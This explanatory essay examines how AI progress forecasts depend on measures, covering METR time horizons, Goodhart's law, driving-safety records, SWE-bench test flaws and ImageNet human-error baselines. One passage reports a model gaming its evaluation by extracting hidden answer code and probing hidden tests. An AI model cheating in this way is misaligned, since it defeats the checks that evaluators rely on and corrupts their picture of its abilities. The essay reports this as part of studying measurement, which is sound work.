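# Forecasting AI progress when performance is hard to measure: driving, perception and software compared

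## What a forecast of an AI capability needs from its measure

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a stated level of ability. Companies use these forecasts to plan products, and governments use them to decide how soon they need rules. Most forecasts that give a date are made by extending the trend of a rising number until it crosses a chosen level. The reliability of the date depends heavily on the number used, and the numbers available differ greatly from one AI ability to another.

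Chess has an unusually good measure of capability, the Elo rating, which is computed from game results in the same way for programs and humans. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one. Anyone who doubts a program's rating can test it in more games. In *General capability*, an essay on the units in which people measure AI, Lewis (2026) points out that skill at a game is nearly the same thing as a high chance of winning it, so the rating leaves little to argue about. He notes that the measure is still imperfect, because the strongest programs would draw almost endlessly from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers therefore start them from lopsided positions to tell them apart.

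No single measure settles whether a car can drive. Its maker can report miles per crash, miles between human takeovers, or the share of recorded street scenes for which the software planned a sensible path. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four reasons why public driving records can fail to support claims about safety. The events counted may not measure safety, the count grows with the number of miles driven, operators' own logging affects which events are recorded, and roads and weather differ between operators. A firm that tests on wide, dry streets can therefore report better figures than a rival that has better software but tests in a rainy old town.

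### The four parts of a dated forecast

Nobody can check a forecast that cars will drive themselves by 2030 until someone specifies four things. The target is the ability being forecast, such as carrying passengers around one named city at any hour with nobody at the wheel. The measure is a rule that turns behaviour into a number, such as injury crashes per million miles. The trend is how that number has changed so far. The threshold is the value at which the forecaster will agree that the cars can drive themselves.

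Targets fail when people do not yet know what the task involves. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog essay from about 2023, argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as engineers solve parts of them. Its main example is driving. Sixteen years after promising results in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a robot-car contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, cars had covered millions of miles with nobody behind the wheel but, according to the essay, were still not ready. That assessment applies only to the time of writing, but the argument still gives a reason to expect early forecasts for such tasks to predict success too soon.

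A trend depends on which period the forecaster picks. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do without help, tracks the length of software task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that this length has doubled every 7 months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every 4 months in 2024. Lewis suspects that the 2024 speed-up comes at least partly from the tests, because the newer ones emphasise the kind of reasoning that newer systems are good at. METR has a related worry that its own comparison across fields may include too many fast trends, because people may tend to build benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for abilities that are about to improve.

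A forecaster can choose the wrong threshold even when the trend line is accurate. For example, they might assume that AI will do a professional's day of work once it completes eight-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against this reading, because the human times in its tests are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor would need than to what someone familiar with the job and its context would need. The true threshold for a day of professional work would therefore be higher than eight hours, but nobody has established how much higher.

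### Construct validity and proxies

A measure of an AI capability may not capture that capability, a problem psychologists described long before there were AI benchmarks. Tests of personality or intelligence are meant to measure qualities that no instrument can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that anyone who interprets a test as a measure of such a quality has to validate that interpretation. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the ability it is said to measure. The measure is a proxy, which people use because they cannot observe the quantity they care about.

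*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, as an illustration. GSM8K's creators wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the test scores each answer by whether it exactly matches the correct one. A forecast about reasoning that uses this score depends on how closely the score tracks reasoning, and mundane details of a test can weaken that link. For example, AIME, an American school contest taken without calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which such models struggle with.

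Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, covering ideas with many competing meanings or no clear one. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate, but the coding errors would have to be very large for the true figures to show good practice. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the result and the capability were the same thing.

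If several benchmarks measure reasoning, they should rank AI models in much the same order, and that order should differ somewhat from the one that knowledge benchmarks produce. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as within each group. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, agreed better with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text gives too little information to tell, and a model can miss that through prejudice or poor reading. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared answer format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between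 two rankings better than a shared concept did.

Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on every test, so their result does not prove that reasoning benchmarks fail to measure reasoning. Still, given their result, a rising "reasoning" score supports a forecast about general test performance better than a forecast about reasoning in particular.

### Goodhart's law

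A valid measure can stop being valid when it is used as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in 1975. Central banks had targeted monetary figures because they moved with inflation, but in most countries that relationship then broke down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) tells this history and credits the popular wording of Goodhart's law to Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It adds that machine learning is unusually prone to this problem because training a system means adjusting it until a chosen number improves.

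*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how a score can stop tracking real quality. Researchers may find that the two go together in one group of systems. If developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score, the old group no longer represents the new one, and the relationship may not hold. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens with AI benchmarks: training on public data that includes the test items, reporting selectively, and tuning a system to its raters' tastes. Branford and Kraft cite Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who said in an interview that the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks when it presented its Llama 4 family in 2025, and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

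In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, especially on how often that discrepancy takes extreme values, with frequent extremes favouring the strong form. In a follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow the goal and the discrepancy to depend on each other, and find that this does not change the nature of the effect as long as extremes are rare in both.

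The strong form could arise in driving if a company rewarded its test team for more miles between human takeovers. The team could raise that figure by improving the software, but also by telling test drivers to wait a little longer before they take the wheel, which would make the streets more dangerous. A forecaster who extrapolated the figure could then correctly predict when it would cross a threshold, even though the cars had not reached the level of safety that the threshold was meant to indicate.

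### Why a percentage cannot show that a system is "twice as good"

Even a valid measure supports only some kinds of arithmetic. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) set out the standard classification of scales. It has three levels, not counting scales that only label things.

| Scale | What the numbers support | Everyday example | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Hardness of minerals | Benchmark percentage, read as ability |
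| Interval | Order and differences | Temperature in Celsius | Elo rating, whose differences give odds |
| Ratio | Order, differences and multiples, because zero is real | Temperature in kelvin | Miles per crash |

*S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which gives a later version of Stevens's table of measurement scales, puts raw scores in the ordinal row beside the hardness of minerals. Suppose last year's system solves 30 of the 100 programming tasks in a benchmark and this year's solves 60. The new system solves twice as many tasks, but we could conclude that it programs twice as well only if we knew that the tasks increase in difficulty by even steps. The 30 extra tasks might all depend on reading one awkward file format, in which case a single fix could account for the entire gain. If those 30 were replaced with much harder tasks, both systems would score 30.

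In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues against inferring speed-ups and slowdowns from benchmark charts, because the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Scores near the top of the scale can also mislead, because a system that moves from 98% to 99% raises its score by only about one per cent but halves its failures, which matter more than the score for a car.

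Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. For forecasting, it helps to attach the scale type to the claim rather than to the number. A percentage of tasks solved is on a ratio scale as a count, so 60 is double 30, but at best it can rank systems by programming ability. Miles per crash is also on a ratio scale as a rate of events, but a car with twice the miles per crash is not necessarily twice as skilled a driver. Lizka is less concerned about measures with natural units like these, including time horizons. Lewis doubts that even a measure in minutes is proportional to ability.

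### The extrapolation formula

If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, its value after t months is the current value times 2 to the power of t divided by the doubling time. Setting that equal to the target value and solving for t gives the formula behind most trend forecasts:

months to target = doubling time × log2(target / current value)

The logarithm counts the doublings that remain. A measure that has to rise eightfold needs three of them.

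METR's comparison of fields gives two doubling times to try. One is the 7 months already mentioned for software tasks. The other is about 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) for Tesla's driver-assistance software, which METR estimated from drivers' records of how far the cars went between human interventions.

| Target as a multiple of the current value | Doublings | Months at a 7-month doubling time | Months at a 20-month doubling time |
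|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 21 | 60 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 23 | 66 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 47 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 70 | 199 |

If nobody can say whether "good enough" means ten times the current value or a hundred times, the forecast is uncertain by log2(10), or 3.3 doublings. A tenfold range adds the same number of doublings anywhere on the scale. At a 7-month doubling time, 3.3 doublings take 23 months. At 20 months they take 66, so two forecasters who accept the same data and the same trend can disagree by five and a half years. A vague threshold therefore widens the range of forecast dates more where progress is slow. Driving has both problems, since its measured trend is the slower of the two and people can reasonably set the bar at the average human driver or well above that.

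A mistake about the current value has the same effect as one about the threshold, because the formula uses only their ratio. A mistake about the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4 months instead of 7, it reaches the hundredfold target after 27 months instead of 47. METR (2026) checked the slower figure by re-estimating the more recent models with a revised task suite, and again got 196 days, or 7 months, for the full period. It kept the old estimates for models from before 2023, so the check covers only part of that period.

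The formula also assumes that the measure has a ratio scale and grows exponentially. A benchmark score of 60% cannot double, and doubling is meaningless on an index with an arbitrary zero, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into a single number. Lewis notes that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on this index was first 2.7 and later 150, purely because the index's makers had reset the scale.

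### What makes performance hard to measure

Some abilities are harder to measure than others, and the biggest obstacle is that the failures that matter may be rare and harmful. Lin and colleagues estimate that demonstrating differences in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. For example, if human drivers cause some kind of crash once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to cover about 300 million miles without one before its operator can claim, with 95% confidence, to do no worse. By then the engineers will probably have replaced the software that drove the early miles. Chess programs are easier to measure because losing a game harms nobody and the program can play another immediately.

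Driving is also hard to measure because the range of situations is open-ended. The rules of chess determine every position that can arise, but no one can list everything that might happen on a street. *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how people disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and how a Cruise car drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Engineers discover such problems in sequence, because a car that cannot hold its lane never drives far enough to meet a fire crew. A test they write today will therefore tend to omit the failures that appear once the cars improve.

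People may also disagree about what counts as good performance. A car that brakes at every possible hazard will avoid some collisions, but it will also annoy its passengers and block the road behind it, and no measurement can settle how to weigh these against each other. Desai and colleagues found a similar conflict in language models, where models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. A single "safety" score would have to weight the two, and a different weighting could reverse the models' ranking.

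A human often corrects the system during the test. When a driver takes the wheel, the event is recorded as a disengagement (an end to automated control), and nobody learns whether the car would have crashed or recovered on its own. The driver also chooses when to switch the system on. METR concedes that this may distort its Tesla figure, because owners may use the software only in conditions they know it can handle.

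## Software tasks: a clear score and its limits

In software, AI forecasters have a measure almost as useful as the Elo rating in chess. Programmers can write tests that check whether code works, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts with little room for dispute. Ordinary benchmark scores are still a poor basis for long forecasts. As *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out, nobody can forecast the scores that AI systems will get in 2035, because nobody has yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge those systems. METR tried to solve this with its time horizon, which puts all systems on one scale based on how long tasks take humans. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the result, quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

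### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours. METR now uses 228 tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering problems and 66 software actions that take less than a minute.

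To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR then runs each AI system on each task several times, and a program scores every run. On some tasks the score is graded, and METR converts it to a pass or fail by comparing it with a score that represents human performance.

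The next step is to fit a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half, so when t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the curve gives 50%. METR then plots the horizons of the leading systems on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

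Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, a fivefold gap typical of the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested. The curve relating success to task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the system a 20% chance on a five-hour task. It gives a 99% chance only on tasks of about 17 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 50% horizon is therefore of little use to a company whose product must almost never fail.

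A 50% chance of success is also an average across tasks, and a system's chance on individual tasks can be very different. METR found that, among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

### Why pass-or-fail scores can jump

Marking each task pass or fail makes systems easy to compare, but it can also make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described this effect in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), when researchers were reporting that language models suddenly acquired abilities such as arithmetic once they reached a certain size. If a task has L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p and makes errors independently, its chance of getting the whole task right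 is p to the power L.

| Steps (L) | Whole task right if p = 0.90 | Whole task right if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from failing nearly all 50-step tasks to passing most of them. A forecaster who watched only the pass rate would have almost no warning of this change. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual rise. The jump can still matter to users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong.

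A time horizon removes much of this effect. In the same example, the model with p = 0.90 completes tasks of about 7 steps half the time, and the model with p = 0.99 completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon roughly ten times longer, so steady percentage cuts in errors produce exponential growth in the horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether success rates halve with each fixed increase in task length, as they do in this example. If they did, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth, so a chain of equally risky steps is only a rough model of real tasks.

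### Doubling times for different periods

Kwa and colleagues first estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR later published these estimates for its original and revised task suites:

| Models included | Original suite, 170 tasks | Revised suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, keeping the original estimates for models before 2023 |
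| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

Much of the variation comes from which period is measured. Recent systems lie above the long-run trend line, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models. The recent speed may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the revised suite, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing.

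Revising the tasks changed METR's estimates for the same AI systems. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and modified 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates at the start of the trend line and higher ones at the end make it steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

A task's difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) lets the data determine the shape of the relationship and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised suite, the leading systems crossed the easier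 range between GPT-4 in 2023, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, at 60 minutes. This may explain some of the fast growth since 2023, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

The doubling time is fairly robust to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no humans completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. This would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope, moving a forecast date by about eight months at a 7-month doubling time. The slope would change if METR had given its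 harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Kwa and colleagues also extended their trend to forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval left out their main worries, that the trend might change and that the tasks might not resemble real work. Early results exceeded the trend of doubling every seven months. On the revised suite, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of 121 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes, compared with the 242 minutes that a single doubling would have given.

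### Running out of long tasks

The same tasks cannot test the forecast much further. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Even below that limit, the human times are uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours and relied on estimates for the others.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, follows METR's rule and leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits the trend. It then extends the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours, which is 125 times the 16-hour limit, or about seven doublings beyond the last point anyone can measure well. The study gives a range for each crossing date, but states that the range reflects only variation between models, not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

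Longer tasks also give a capable system more opportunities to cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

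| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The lowest and highest are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 32 months of progress at a 7-month doubling time. Each rule is defensible, because a cheating run shows neither that the model could have done the task honestly nor that it could not have. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible judgement about risk, but forecasters cannot use it as new evidence for the trend.

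METR has since extended its tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Such tasks are closer to research work, but a person has to mark them, so their scores lose some of the clarity that made software attractive to forecasters.

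### Joining two versions of a measure

METR's trend since 2019 joins results from both suites, because some of its oldest models were no longer available to rerun and others needed large changes to the software that lets them use tools. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, examines what such a join does. He took seven systems that METR had measured on both suites and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons:

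log2(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log2(old horizon)

If the slope were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and a forecaster could divide by that factor to combine the two sets of results without changing the doubling time. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponds to an increase by a factor of 2 to the power 1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one. The old suite's doubling time of 165 days since 2023 would therefore shrink to 137 days, close to the 131 that METR reports.

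On a chart that joins the two suites, growth would therefore appear to speed up by about a fifth where the new suite begins, even if the systems had improved at a constant pace. A hundredfold rise takes 36 months at a doubling time of 165 days and 30 months at 137 days, so the change of suite alone would bring the forecast date forward by six months. The slope does not show which suite better reflects real ability.

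The 95% confidence interval for Costa's estimate runs from 1.021 to 1.390, and at the lower end the distortion would be negligible. He calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both suites. The safest course for a forecaster is to fit the trend within one version and treat the difference between versions as part of the uncertainty.

Some forecasters prefer to relate ability to the computing power used in training, because a forecast based on dates alone cannot account for a slowdown in spending. Costa also looked for data to support this kind of forecast, but found only seven systems out of 62 with both a training-compute estimate and a METR horizon. Developers of closed systems often do not disclose compute, and he found no METR horizon for any of the 35 open-weight systems (those that anyone can download). METR did measure some open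 models, such as DeepSeek-R1, on its original suite, so Costa's use of the revised suite may explain part of this gap. A more serious problem may be that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's programme. If METR's tasks consistently favour AI in some way, forecasters have little independent data for detecting that bias.

### Errors in the tests

A test suite can also mark correct code as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, scored with automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

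OpenAI chose the problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it still represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memorised answers to faulty tests. A forecaster who counts the benchmark as solved at 95% could be predicting when models will have memorised enough answers to reach that score.

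Estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the measured trend here too. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on the team's own tasks. They think the benchmark's annotators, who imagined an engineer already familiar with the code, underestimated how long the easiest problems would take a newcomer. This would make early models look weaker than they were and later growth look faster.

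### From passing tests to finished software

Most people who forecast software ability care about real work, which rarely comes with automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. By comparison, a model with an 11-hour horizon in METR's tests would succeed on roughly three-quarters of three-hour tasks, if its curve were as steep as the one in the earlier example. The success of OpenAI's agents also varied with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

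Forecasters disagree about whether AI performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a constant lag, which would delay a forecast by a fixed time, or also improves more slowly, which would keep widening the gap. Kwa and colleagues found evidence for a constant lag. They rated their tasks for "messiness", using features such as whether the environment changes while the system works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

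OpenAI's figures at lower success rates look better than that. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. If the mix of tasks stayed much the same, the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Progress in the length of tasks agents complete 50% of the time may have continued while progress at 80% lagged, which would matter for any product that has to work most of the time.

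Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written changes that had passed, and reported in 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. That estimate accounts for maintainers also rejecting some human-written changes. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so the result probably understates what they could achieve with some guidance.

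METR also measured whether AI saves developers time. In a 2025 trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial covered a small group and the tools of early 2025, but it showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

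METR's 2026 follow-up suggested that AI sped developers up. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers now refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. The true speed-up was therefore likely larger, but METR could no longer use the experiment to estimate its size.

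The same caution applies to recent claims from inside AI companies. In a METR study of Anthropic, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These figures measure different things, since a researcher can write code much faster and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. If the benchmark figure is closer to the actual speedup in AI development, a forecast based on the productivity figure would be far too fast.

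Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software development more broadly. AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. One likely reason is that people still have to review the code, fix what breaks and decide what is worth shipping. A company that plans product launches around a coding benchmark would need to know how much of each gain remains after those steps, which neither the benchmark nor the time horizon measures.

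## Image recognition and object detection: when a better score means better seeing

Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, were scoring their systems automatically long before coding agents existed. People label a set of pictures once, and a program then compares each new system's answers with the labels. To extrapolate from the long records of progress this has produced, a forecaster has to know which mistakes lower a system's score and whether those are the mistakes that matter to its users.

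### Scoring classifiers and detectors

An image classifier names the main object in a picture. Its top-1 error is the share of pictures for which its best guess differs from the label, and its top-5 error is the share for which none of its five best guesses matches the label. ImageNet, the best-known test, has 1,000 classes, and many of its pictures show several objects. If a classifier's best guess is an object in the picture other than the labelled one, top-1 error counts a mistake, but top-5 error doesn't as long as the label is among the other four guesses.

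An object detector must also locate things, so it draws a box around each object and gives the box a confidence score. The scoring program divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and counts a hit if the result is high enough. KITTI, a driving benchmark, requires at least 70% for cars. Suppose a car seen from above is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide. A box of the right size that is half a metre too far forward shares 7 of 9 square metres with the true one, or 78%, and counts as a hit. If the box is a full metre off, the overlap is 60%, which counts as both a missed car and a false detection. The overlap is the same whether the box is too near or too far, but software that places the vehicle ahead too far away will brake too late.

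Average precision combines hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose a test contains four cars and a detector reports five boxes. The scoring program ranks the boxes by confidence and works down the list, computing precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real cars found so far):

| Rank | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 100% | 25% |
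| 2 | Correct | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | False | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | Correct | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | False | 60% | 75% |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a detector finds three of four cars, and its precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 as it finds each one. Each car found adds a quarter of the precision at that point and the missed car adds nothing, so the score is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.69. The score would be the same whether the missed car was parked 80 metres away or standing directly ahead. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this score over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

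nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has a score designed for driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, explain that a small shift can reduce the overlap for a pedestrian to zero, so nuScenes counts hits by the distance between the centres of the boxes instead. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) then gives half its weight to mAP and half to the quality of the hits:

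NDS = ½ × [mAP + average of (1 − error)]

The average covers five errors, each capped at 1: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a car is parked. A detector with an mAP of 0.50 and errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 gets an NDS of ½ × (0.50 + 0.72) = 0.61, where 0.72 is one minus the average error. Forecasters can use NDS to rank detectors but cannot sensibly apply a doubling time to it, because the formula mixes metres with radians at weights its designers chose.

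### ImageNet and the "human-level" comparison

ImageNet's annual contest ran from 2010 to 2017. The winners' top-5 error fell from 28% in 2010 to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015 and 2.3% in 2017. Few AI benchmarks have produced such a steady record, and many people wanted to know when the error rate would fall below that of humans.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, describes how they measured human error. They built an interface that let a person choose up to five of the 1,000 classes for each picture. Untrained people tend to overlook classes they do not know are on the list, so the organisers relied mainly on annotators who had learned a large portion of it. One annotator had an error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. The other had an error of 12.0% on a different sample, compared with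 5.8% for GoogLeNet. From 204 pictures that both people labelled, the organisers also estimated an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%, counting a picture as wrong only if both people got it wrong.

The 5.1% is therefore the error rate of one well-prepared person on an unfamiliar sorting task. Of the three human error rates, the contest winners beat 12.0% in 2013, 5.1% in 2015 and 2.4% in 2017. Nobody disputed the machines' scores, but a forecast of "human-level" image recognition could have come true in any of those years, depending on which human figure was used.

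### Stable rankings and unstable levels

Researchers had by then tuned classifiers on the same test pictures for years, so the falling error might have reflected familiarity with the test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet pictures and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 ones, but the classifiers' ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

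Each point that newer classifiers gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new pictures. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the gains should have been smaller on the new pictures than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that classifiers performed poorly even with this small change.

The old test thus ranked classifiers well but overstated how accurate they would be on new pictures. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on the old test and 68% on the new one, and each further point on the old test brings 1.1 points on the new one. When it reaches 90% on the old test, it will score only 79% on the new one. A company that needs 90% on its customers' photographs would have to wait longer than the ImageNet trend implies, and perhaps longer still if those photographs differed from ImageNet more than Recht's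 did.

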